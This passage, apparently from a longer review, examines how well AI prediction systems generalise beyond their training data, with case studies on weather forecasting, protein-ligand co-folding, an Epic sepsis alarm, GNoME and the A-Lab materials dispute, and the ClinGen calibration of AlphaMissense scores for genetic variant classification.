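The AI ensembles did better, and their probabilities were well calibrated even for records. But the result depends partly on which estimate of the actual weather is used as the reference. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for that year and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned the two AI models. Results against ERA5 were mixed. The AI ensembles again did better against data from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records still exceeded all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS.

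For heat, the newer AI models have overtaken the physics-based ensemble at forecasting local records. Forecasting an event with no precedent anywhere is a separate matter, as a storm in Dubai illustrates. In April 2024 the area received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, 2026) then trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms elsewhere never exceeded 30 millimetres. The new version still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres. The original had evidently relied on heavier storms in other regions, and the team found no evidence that GraphCast could extrapolate from weaker ones.

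A case within the training range can still be difficult. The same researchers tested GraphCast on the five heaviest rainfalls of this type from 2020 to 2023, which reached about 90 to 100 millimetres. It forecast peaks of only 30 to 60, although its training data included a rainfall of 126. This is partly because these networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, so their forecasts flatten sharp peaks. Unusual behaviour also causes problems. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn.

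Cyclone forecasts show how uneven the progress is. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind's FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the IFS ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. The peak winds it predicted were still too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones largely corrects this by training on observed storms, which supplies the missing cases, but it still needs such cases to learn from.

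### Molecules that resemble the training data

Chemists who want to know how a drug sits in a protein can use a co-folding model, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of both together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives AlphaFold 3's success rate on a standard benchmark as 80.5%, where success means placing the molecule within 2 ångströms of its experimental position.

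Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, asked how much of this depends on having seen something similar. To test AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, they collected 2,600 high-quality structures released after the models' training data ended, a set they call Runs N' Poses. For each structure, they searched the training data for the closest match, comparing both the pocket and how the molecule lies in it. Accuracy fell steadily as the match became poorer, to about 20% for the least familiar cases, according to IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*.

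The average over such a set depends heavily on its mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases. The version described in Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* has 2,073 cases, with 477 in the most familiar group and only 76 in the least familiar. A 20% success rate on 76 cases is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, but would still be far below the headline figure. The models did worst with molecules that appeared in only one pocket in their training data. They did somewhat better with cofactors, helper molecules that bind to many different proteins, so variety in that data seems to help. Walters points out in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that two newer models, PEARL and OF3p, still do worse on less familiar cases.

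Unfamiliar cases might simply be harder, so lower accuracy on them doesn't by itself prove memorisation. Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested for memorisation more directly by changing the protein so that the molecule should no longer bind. In one test they replaced the residues lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold the molecule. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. The models tended to keep the molecule where it had been, sometimes overlapping the new atoms. A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, so the position alone is not strong evidence against it. A bigger problem is that its confidence could stay high for a physically impossible arrangement.

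Proteins that switch between two folds raise the same suspicion. Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 structures with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. They obtained both folds for 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in the training data, and for one of the seven outside it. Seven is a very small sample, and if the true rate were 35%, there would still be a 23% chance of one success or none. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores are better evidence, because they tended to be lower for structures that matched the experimentally known alternative fold. A biologist who kept only the most confident prediction would usually not learn that a second fold existed.

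### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

A record can also fail to carry over even when no individual case is extreme. Epic, a medical-records software company, sold American hospitals a tool that scored patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's figures, the tool gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76 to 83% of the time.

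*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. When a stay with sepsis was compared with one without, the tool gave the sepsis stay the higher risk score 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. At the alarm level the hospital used, it raised an alarm in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis. Some of the gap between this result and Epic's own may come from the definition of sepsis, because Epic had relied partly on billing records and the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

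In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the tool. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the score depend less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The antibiotics change matters because a doctor who orders them may already suspect an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the original tool's figure at Michigan dropped to 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

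Michigan discovered all of this through an ordinary comparison using its own records, and any large hospital could have done the same before switching the alarm on.

### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

When the answers are slow or expensive to get, a user needs some warning before acting. One approach is to measure how far a new case lies from the training data. Zhang and colleagues count a case as outside the range if at least one variable goes beyond its past extremes. A more general test is whether the case lies outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the training points. With very many variables, nearly every new case lies outside the hull, so the test hardly separates familiar cases from strange ones.

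The simpler range test produces both false alarms and missed failures. It would have flagged the Dubai storm, which two of the models forecast well. A worldwide check on air pressure would have passed the Category 5 hurricanes that FourCastNet got wrong, because mid-latitude storms in its training data had pressures just as low. Distance from the training data is useful only if it measures the kind of similarity the system depends on, and finding out which kind that is can require a research project.

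It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a model's good record applies to a new case. Forecasters know whether a heatwave breaks the temperature record only once it has happened, and a model with a soft ceiling won't forecast the value that would warn them. The similarity scores in Runs N' Poses use the experimental position of the molecule, which is what the chemist is trying to find out, so she has to compare protein sequences and the molecules themselves instead.

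Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree. They should disagree more where the data don't determine the answer. This works well on reasonably familiar cases. WeatherNext Cyclones combines several such networks, and the spread of its track forecasts matches their typical error at most ranges. But for Hurricane Lee, Sun and colleagues ran five separately trained networks whose training data included no strong cyclones, each from 51 slightly different starting conditions. All 255 forecasts had the storm weakening at first, when it was about to intensify rapidly. Zhang and colleagues also found that different companies' AI models tend to make errors on the same records, possibly because they share training data. Agreement among such models is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models.

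Perturbation tests, such as those of Masters and colleagues, change the input in a way that should change the answer. A chemist can run one on her own protein in an afternoon without knowing the true structure, and it can expose a confident error that neither a confidence score nor a second similar model would reveal. The test only works if she knows what the change should do. Passing is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a model might correctly move a molecule out of a blocked pocket and still place it 4 ångströms from its true position when the pocket is open.

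The remaining approach is to check predictions against physical laws. In a real cyclone, the winds a little above the surface roughly balance the difference in pressure between the centre and the edge. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's storms broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even in the fully trained version, which forecast the storms' strength fairly well. The check would therefore have rejected good and bad forecasts alike. Chalumeau and colleagues found that forecasts can also be physically consistent but wrong. In the storms of the operational AI models, wind and pressure varied together much as they do in the reference data, but the winds were too weak.

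### Experts and physics-based models fail too

Defenders of AI forecasts can reply that the alternatives also fail on unfamiliar cases, and the evidence supports them. During the heatwave of 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble issued 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave a realistic chance of such heat. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the National Hurricane Center's intensity forecasts were less accurate when storms strengthened rapidly, according to CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University. Doctors also miss cases. Even the poor sepsis alarm at Michigan picked out 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, though it raised about 38 alarms for every such patient it found.

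The reply is a good argument against holding AI to a standard that nothing else meets. For record heat, a forecaster who chose the uncorrected physics-based ensemble over the AI ones would have missed more records. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally risky as events become more extreme. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the physics-based model's error on cold records stayed almost constant however far the temperature fell below the old record, while the AI models' errors kept growing. The physics-based model's equations hold even at temperatures never before measured in that place. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a limit on how far AI models can extrapolate.

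The two kinds of model also tend to fail on different occasions, so they are more useful together than alone. In early October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it made landfall. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's forecast was right from the outset. Nobody could have known that in advance, but the disagreement was a reason to prepare both coasts. Alet and colleagues found that, over many storms, adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the blend of models that American forecasters use cut the blend's track error by 28% on average and its intensity error by 6%.

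Zhang and colleagues recommend paying for both kinds of model and running them side by side. Most AI models also still need a physics-based system to estimate the current conditions from which they start each forecast. A weather service that closed its physics-based system to save money would lose a second forecast to compare with the AI model's and, for now, the data its AI model starts from.

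## What happens when predictions are tested in the laboratory?

Biologists and chemists usually have to run an experiment to find out whether a prediction was right. The result supports the prediction only if the experiment could have contradicted it. Experiments that use AlphaFold's structures to interpret X-ray data meet this condition well. A prominent set of experiments on computer-predicted crystals did not, because the software used to interpret the measurements relied on the predictions being tested.

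### A predicted structure that makes X-ray data readable

When X-rays pass through a protein crystal, they produce a pattern of thousands of spots. Each spot comes from a wave with a height and a phase, which is the position of its crests relative to those of the other waves. A crystallographer has to add up all the waves to get a map of the protein's electrons. Two waves of equal height reinforce each other if their crests coincide, and cancel out if the crests of one meet the troughs of the other, so the map depends on the phases as well as the heights. But the detector records only the brightness of each spot, which gives the height but not the phase.

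Molecular replacement estimates the missing phases from a guess at the protein's structure. A program takes the structure of a similar protein, turns and shifts it until it would produce roughly the measured spots, calculates the phases from it, and combines them with the measured heights. About 80% of recent crystal structures relied on this method (Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues, 2023, *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*). It works best if the guess is within 1 to 2 ångströms of the true structure over about half of the protein. Without a good guess, crystallographers need a further measurement, such as the unusual way certain atoms in the crystal scatter X-rays of a chosen wavelength.

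The team tested whether AlphaFold could supply the guess. They took all 215 unique protein structures that laboratories had solved with that extra measurement and released between December 2021 and June 2022, well after AlphaFold's training data ended in April 2018. These were hard cases, because laboratories typically take the extra measurement when they expect molecular replacement to fail. The team left the measurement out and ran an automatic procedure on the remaining data. The program found a position for the prediction in the crystal in 208 cases. The team counted a case as a success if the final map had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a map calculated from the laboratory's own structure. 187 of the 215 cases (87%) succeeded, with an average correlation of 0.84.

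A map made with AlphaFold's phases will look somewhat like AlphaFold's prediction even where the prediction is wrong. The heights, however, come from the crystal alone, and AlphaFold made its first predictions from sequences without seeing them. If a predicted structure reproduces thousands of measured heights, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Crystallographers make the check stricter by setting aside some of the spots and never using them to adjust the structure. For those spots they calculate

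free R = Σ |measured height − calculated height| / Σ measured height

A perfect match would give 0. The successes had a median of 0.30, which is normal for a largely correct structure that still lacks water and other small molecules. Most of the failures were above 0.5 or had a poor score for the fit in the crystal. A crystallographer with a new protein can therefore usually tell whether the method has worked without already knowing the protein's structure.

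The data can also correct the prediction. For one protein, the first prediction was off by 2.9 ångströms overall. The map was clear where the prediction was right and blurred where it was wrong. Automatic rebuilding produced a structure that matched 90% of the chain, with an error of 0.1 ångströms over that part. The team then gave the rebuilt structure to AlphaFold as a template, and the next prediction was off by 0.5 ångströms.

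Molecular replacement needs only a roughly correct backbone, so success is weak evidence that a prediction's fine details are correct. Maps from the same set of proteins revealed AlphaFold's misplaced side chains, as described in the section on confidence scores.

Sometimes a prediction explains data that nobody could otherwise interpret. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind staff (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), describes how researchers imaging Mce1, a group of proteins that transports fats in mycobacteria, saw a protein in their map that they didn't recognize. They traced its backbone, searched the AlphaFold database for a similar shape and found a protein called LucB. When they then purified Mce1, LucB came with it. This experiment didn't depend on AlphaFold and could have ruled LucB out.

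### How GNoME predicts that a crystal is stable

Chemists looking for new battery or chip materials prefer stable crystals, because unstable ones tend to break up into other compounds. GNoME, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, predicts a crystal's energy from its atoms and their arrangement. Whether that energy is low enough for the crystal to be stable depends on what else the same atoms could form.

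Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, on a scale where the pure elements are at 0. The atoms in a proposed new compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture of pure A and AB, with half of the atoms in each and an average energy of −0.5. A₃B is stable if its energy is lower than the mixture's, for example −0.55, but at −0.45 it could lower its energy by splitting into the mixture. On a graph of energy against composition, the lines joining the stable compounds make up the convex hull. It is the same kind of shape as the hull around training data in the previous section, but only the lower edge matters here.

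Each new compound can move the hull. A₂B, at −0.68, has lower energy than a mixture of A and AB, which averages −0.67. But if A₃B exists at −0.55, a mixture of A₃B and AB averages −0.70, and A₂B is no longer stable. GNoME therefore has two headline figures. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the compounds in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the hull.

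To find them, the team generated over a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. GNoME picked the promising ones, and a program calculated their energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. The results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of GNoME's picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. When GNoME had only a chemical formula, the share rose from less than 3% to 33%. The figure in earlier work was about 1%.

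### Why a calculation is only a proxy

These hit rates show that GNoME is good at predicting the outcome of a DFT calculation, but DFT itself makes errors. When Merchant and colleagues rechecked some of the crystals with a more accurate version of the theory, 84% of those with two or three elements and 87% of those with four still came out as stable, so about one in seven failed before anyone had tried to make it. DFT can also wrongly rate a material as unstable. It puts LaMnO₃, an oxide that chemists have often made, 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, which would make it highly unstable.

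The calculations also assume a temperature of absolute zero and a fixed place for every atom, whereas chemists make most of these compounds in a furnace. Even if a crystal is stable, chemists may not know a way to make it.

The direct evidence for GNoME is that 736 of its 381,000 structures match crystals that other researchers made independently. The candidates came from database snapshots of March 2021, so crystals that chemists made later are a fair test. Nobody has tried to make most of the other structures, so this 0.2% is not a success rate. The matches also don't show how often GNoME is wrong, because chemists don't record failed attempts in the database. Chemists have also used GNoME's energies to guide their experiments, and Aykol (2024), of Google DeepMind, cites a group that made new chlorides this way.

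In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list of predicted compounds and found "scant evidence" of any that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. A more common problem is that the predicted crystals are too ordered. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. Their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. The mixed crystal would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

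Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the full list and found a known structure matching each one, usually with higher symmetry. By the formula for clean records, ten matches out of ten are still consistent with up to 26% of the list, or about 100,000 entries, having new structures. This is strong evidence against most of the list being structurally new, but weak evidence that hardly any of it is. The two chemists expect the list to include some strikingly new compounds, and they consider the overall compositions credible.

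Silicon Republic reported that Google DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper. By 2025, critics who regarded many of the crystals as duplicates were calling for a retraction, according to a news report reposted on a message board as *OT*.

### The A-Lab dispute

Making hundreds of thousands of crystals by hand would take too long, so a group in Berkeley, California, built a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab. Its robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and measure the product with X-rays. One set of models proposes recipes based on the published literature, another interprets the X-ray pattern, and a separate program suggests a new recipe if the first ones fail. The group chose target compounds that were stable or very nearly so according to DFT predictions in the Materials Project, a public database, and also checked them against Google DeepMind's data.

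The first version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023) claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, or 71%, as Chemistry World summarised it.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Of the 36 syntheses that they counted as full successes by the A-Lab's standard, 35 had at least one of these problems:

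| Problem | Syntheses affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The A-Lab team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

The predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, is ordered, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak. The measured pattern lacks that peak and matches an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. Five other products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from printed graphs, and they don't regard their fits as definitive.

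The A-Lab team accepted part of this criticism in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They explained that they had used "novel" to mean new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the reanalysis. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

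*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard, the A-Lab did well at making compounds from a list, with a corrected success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%, but the claim that it had discovered dozens of new compounds has not held up.

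### When the measurement depends on the prediction

Developers trained the software that read the A-Lab's X-ray patterns on patterns simulated from the targets' predicted structures, along with patterns of known crystals. The training data included no measured pattern for any of the targets. If a prediction put the atoms in the wrong order, the software learned to recognise the wrong crystal. It could then report a match when the sample was only a very similar material, and the measurement would appear to confirm the mistake.

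Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 20% chance that a synthesis has produced the predicted, ordered compound, and an 80% chance that it has produced the known, disordered one. The X-ray pattern would match the prediction 95% of the time for the ordered compound and 90% of the time for the disordered one. A match then raises the chance of the ordered compound from 20% to 21%. If the disordered compound matched only 5% of the time, a match would raise that chance to 83%. For a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen on the A-Lab's list, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays in nearly the same way, so even a perfect reading of the pattern couldn't have shown which version had been made.

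Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a new material should first try to explain the data with known ones, including leftover ingredients and plausible by-products. They also want a separate measurement of which elements the sample contains, which several chemical societies already require. That measurement needs a nearly pure sample, because for a mixture it gives only the average composition. But the A-Lab had counted a product as a success if more than half of it was the target.

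### Hit rates since the A-Lab

Later campaigns have tested whether a material is useful as well as whether it exists. *בינה מלאכותית סרקה 150 מיליון הרכבי חומרים* (Blizovsky, September 2026) describes a search by researchers in Seoul for lead-free ceramics for capacitors in electric cars. They used language models to collect data from 448 papers, combined the data with physical rules and machine learning, and narrowed about 150 million possible compositions down to 37. They made two of these, and both kept a high dielectric constant (a measure of how well a material stores electrical energy) at high temperatures.

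Two out of two is encouraging and is good evidence for those two ceramics, but it is much weaker evidence for the method. A method that worked only 22% of the time would still produce that result one time in 20. The researchers also chose which two to make, so the result can't be generalized to the other 35.

A feature in Nature describes researchers who found some of the compounds proposed in work by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta unoriginal, unfeasible or unsuitable for their purpose. Far more materials have been discovered by computation than have been made. In *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials tested seven general-purpose models. The best model averaged four computed discoveries per run, but only one material across all seven models had a plausible synthesis route. The review *From prediction to realization* calls the gap between prediction and synthesis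 the field's central challenge.

For designed proteins, the best-documented gain comes from filtering. Designers looking for a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell, often generate thousands of candidates by computer but can test only some of them. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a group that added an AlphaFold check to a pipeline that had used only physical energy calculations. The group kept a design only if the average predicted aligned error (PAE) between the two chains was below 10 ångströms. In laboratory tests, the success rate was 8 to 30 times as high as without the filter. The absolute success rate could still be low. If one in 1,000 designs bound its target without the filter, an eightfold gain would still mean that more than 99% of the selected designs failed.

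### Designs that the same predictor made and graded

AlphaFold was a useful filter there because it had played no part in making the designs. Other groups use AlphaFold to make the designs themselves. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe one that began with random sequences and kept changing them to raise AlphaFold's confidence in the resulting structure. This method guarantees high confidence, so a high score is weak evidence that the protein will fold as predicted. The search favours sequences for which AlphaFold's confidence is too high, for the same reason that the best-scoring of many candidates tends to do worse than its score suggests.

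Suppose 100 designs in a pool of 10,000 would bind the target. An independent filter that passes 60% of the binders and 5% of the non-binders selects 60 binders and 495 non-binders, so 11% of the selected designs work instead of 1%. Now suppose the designer has already optimized every candidate to score highly on the same filter, so that it passes 99% of both groups. Only 1% of the selected designs work, even though all of them have high scores.

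A second predictor is a weak check if it shares the first one's mistakes. AI weather models often share mistakes, and protein structure predictors may too, because most learned from the Protein Data Bank. The group that used AlphaFold to invent structures later designed new sequences for them with a separate program, ProteinMPNN. This reduces the problem, but an experiment is still needed to show that the proteins fold. GNoME's predictions also need experimental tests, because its hit rate of over 80% came from the kind of calculation that had trained it.

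### What a convincing test needs

In a prospective test, researchers make their predictions before doing the experiment. They should also register the predictions and the criterion for success in advance. The A-Lab team fitted disordered versions of some targets after the ordered versions had fitted poorly. If the team had stated in advance whether a disordered version would count as a success, critics could have objected to that rule, but not to the team switching versions after a poor fit.

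The person or program that reads the measurements should not have access to the prediction. If that is impractical, someone else should reinterpret the raw data, as happened with the A-Lab.

Controls are just as important. The A-Lab attempted 50 compounds that DFT predicted to be stable and seven that it predicted to be slightly unstable. Within that narrow range, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between the calculated energy and success. They attempted no compounds that DFT predicted to be clearly unstable, so the 63% success rate doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. Suppose a laboratory tried 30 compounds that a system recommended and 30 that it rejected, and made 19 of the recommended compounds and 12 of the rejected ones. The system would appear to have raised the success rate from 40% to 63%. But with so few attempts, the 95% interval for the difference runs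 from about −1 to 48 percentage points, so even this test would leave some doubt about whether the system had helped.

A system should also be compared with simpler methods. The binder designers compared their results with those of the energy-only pipeline. For new crystals, an obvious comparison is with a chemist who replaces an element in a known compound with a similar one. All ten entries that Cheetham and Seshadri sampled resembled known crystals, so a laboratory would need to make that comparison before crediting GNoME with finding what a chemist could not.

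Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that researchers state both what their evidence supports and the stronger claim it does not support. For a robotic laboratory, the supported claim might be that it made certain targets under specified conditions. Researchers would need separate evidence to claim that the targets are new or useful in a product. The original title of the A-Lab paper made the stronger claim that its materials were novel.

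However, the A-Lab team published its failures, which were among the most useful results. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. Of the 17 compounds the A-Lab could not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and the team later made two of those by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures. One target failed because an ingredient evaporated, and another because the sample melted and would not crystallise. Another was unstable according to the calculation itself. The remaining three probably failed because the calculated energies were wrong, so better recipes would probably not have helped.

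## How much weight do official rules give a prediction?

A genetics laboratory has to report to a doctor, so it can't set aside a prediction it doubts until someone runs a better experiment, as a chemist can. Suppose it finds a change, or variant, in one of a patient's genes that nobody has described before. If the variant causes disease, she may need surgery or extra screening, and her relatives may want a test. If it is harmless, all of that would be unnecessary. The best evidence would come from a large family in which the variant and the disease occur together, or from an experiment on the altered protein, but for most rare variants the laboratory has neither. It does usually have a prediction, because several narrow systems have scored almost every possible missense variant, the type that swaps one amino acid for another.

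In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published joint rules for weighing evidence on whether a genetic variant causes disease. Laboratories use them to put each variant into one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. The rules counted computer predictions only as "supporting" evidence, the lowest level, and only if several programs agreed. ClinGen, a consortium that develops standards for clinical genetics, has since recommended a scale on which a high enough score from a single program can count as strong evidence.

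### From a score to points

AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold, gives each missense variant a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely to be harmful. Its developers trained it to distinguish variants that people are known to carry from variants not found in anyone, because natural selection tends to remove harmful ones. They did not train it on doctors' verdicts. The score is therefore related to the chance of disease but is not an estimate of that chance for a particular patient.

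The developers call a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores above 0.564, as 32% of all possible missense variants do. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) object in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* that doctors already use this phrase for a conclusion based on several kinds of evidence. In the statistical version of the rules, the phrase means there is at least a 90% probability that the variant is pathogenic.

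ClinGen's scale rests on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a result is among harmful variants than among harmless ones. Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

odds of harm after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of harm before it

Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, worked out the ratio each level of evidence must have for the existing rules to give sensible probabilities. On their scale, each point of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.406. The table combines their figures with Bergquist and colleagues' score ranges for AlphaMissense.

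| Evidence of harm | Points | Minimum likelihood ratio | Chance of harm on this evidence alone | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 0.170–0.791 |
| Supporting | 1 | 2.4 | 10% | 0.792–0.905 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.8 | 21% | 0.906–0.971 |
| Between moderate and strong | 3 | 13.9 | 39% | 0.972–0.989 |
| Strong | 4 | 33.5 | 61% | 0.990 or more |
| Very strong | 8 | 1,124 | 98% | Never reached |

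The developers' cutoff of 0.564 is in the top row, so a variant they call likely pathogenic may earn no points. Scores below 0.170 count as evidence that a variant is harmless.

### Setting the thresholds

The percentages in the table depend on the prior probability, which is the chance that a variant is harmful before anyone looks at its score. Pejaver and colleagues estimated it from gnomAD, a database of genetic variation in the general population. They took rare missense variants in genes linked to disease and repeatedly removed the one most similar to a known harmful variant. Once they had removed 4.41% of the variants, the rest were much less similar to known harmful ones, so they used 4.41% as their estimate.

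To find the score thresholds, they took variants with known effects from ClinVar, a public archive where laboratories post their classifications. They kept rare missense variants that a laboratory had classified as harmful or harmless, and dropped those with conflicting or unexplained classifications. They also dropped variants used to train the predictors, where the training lists were available. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.

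For each score a predictor gave, they looked at a narrow window of similar scores containing at least 100 of these variants. Suppose a window holds 90 harmful variants and 10 harmless ones, and the whole collection is evenly split between the two. The likelihood ratio is then 9. ClinVar contains far more harmful variants than a random sample of people would, so the 90% share in the window overstates the chance of harm. With a prior of 4.41%, the chance is 29%.

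A ratio of 9 would be moderate evidence, but an estimate from 100 variants is imprecise. The team therefore resampled the data 10,000 times and used the lower end of the plausible range. Here the lower end is about 5.7, just short of the 5.79 required for moderate evidence, so the score would count only as supporting. Each threshold is the lowest score above which every window passes this stricter test.

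They then checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar in 2020. Nearly every score band was at least as informative as its label required. Four of the 13 predictors they tested could supply strong evidence of harm and moderate evidence of harmlessness. The developers' own cutoffs for three popular older programs did badly. CADD's suggested cutoff of 20 would mark 65% of the population variants as damaging, yet a score of exactly 20 is moderate evidence that a variant is harmless.

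Bergquist and colleagues applied the same procedure to newer predictors. AlphaMissense reached the strong level, but by this measure it was at best modestly better than the older ones. Its scores counted as some evidence of harm for 12.5% of the population variants, compared with 13.3% for REVEL, a predictor from 2016. EVE, another new predictor, had no score for about half of the harmless variants, and the team declined to recommend thresholds based on the rest.

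### One variant worked through

Suppose the patient's variant has an AlphaMissense score of 0.95, which is moderate evidence. The odds before the prediction are 0.0441 / 0.9559, or 0.0461. Using the minimum ratio for that level, the laboratory gets

odds = 5.79 × 0.0461 = 0.267, so probability = 0.267 / 1.267 ≈ 21%

The variant is almost five times as likely to be harmful as it was before, but it's still probably harmless. If an experiment on the protein then gives strong evidence of harm, the odds become 33.53 × 0.267, or 8.96, which is a probability of 90%, and the laboratory can report the variant as likely pathogenic. Without the prediction, the experiment would have given 61%, which is too low to report the variant that way.

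If the laboratory had mistaken the score of 0.95 for a 95% probability, the same experiment would have raised that probability to 99.8%. This would have put the variant in the top class, pathogenic, which starts at 99%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The rules also give points to a variant in a part of the protein where harmful changes cluster, but a predictor's score usually reflects that part's importance already. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend capping the combined points for prediction and location at four. Without the cap, strong evidence from the prediction and moderate evidence from the location would add up to six points, raising the chance of harm from 61% to 90%.

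Under the rules, laboratories should also choose one predictor before seeing any scores. Suppose each of four predictors wrongly finds moderate evidence of harm for 5% of harmless variants, and their errors are independent. A laboratory that tried all four and kept the most alarming score would wrongly find such evidence for 19% of harmless variants.

No missense predictor exceeds four points for harm, so a prediction can't make a variant likely pathogenic without other evidence. But Pejaver and colleagues suggest, as an interim measure, that a prediction providing moderate evidence of harmlessness could be enough by itself to call a variant likely benign. Most rare variants are harmless, so this evidence raises the probability that a variant is harmless from 95.6% to 99.2%. Up to about one in 127 of the variants classified this way would still be harmful, and a patient who carries one might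 miss the screening she needs.

Some geneticists worried that the new scale would produce too many strong predictions. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 research participants with rare diseases and found a median of one strongly flagged variant per person (range zero to four), which is few enough for a laboratory to review by hand.

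### Why the known variants are an imperfect reference

All these figures rest on the assumption that ClinVar's classifications are correct. But laboratories have used computer predictions to help classify variants for years, so some classifications depend partly on earlier programs. Suppose an older program's predictions were the deciding factor in classifying 200 variants, and 40 of those predictions were wrong. A new program that makes the same predictions will appear to make no errors on those variants, while a better one that gets all 200 right will appear to make 40.

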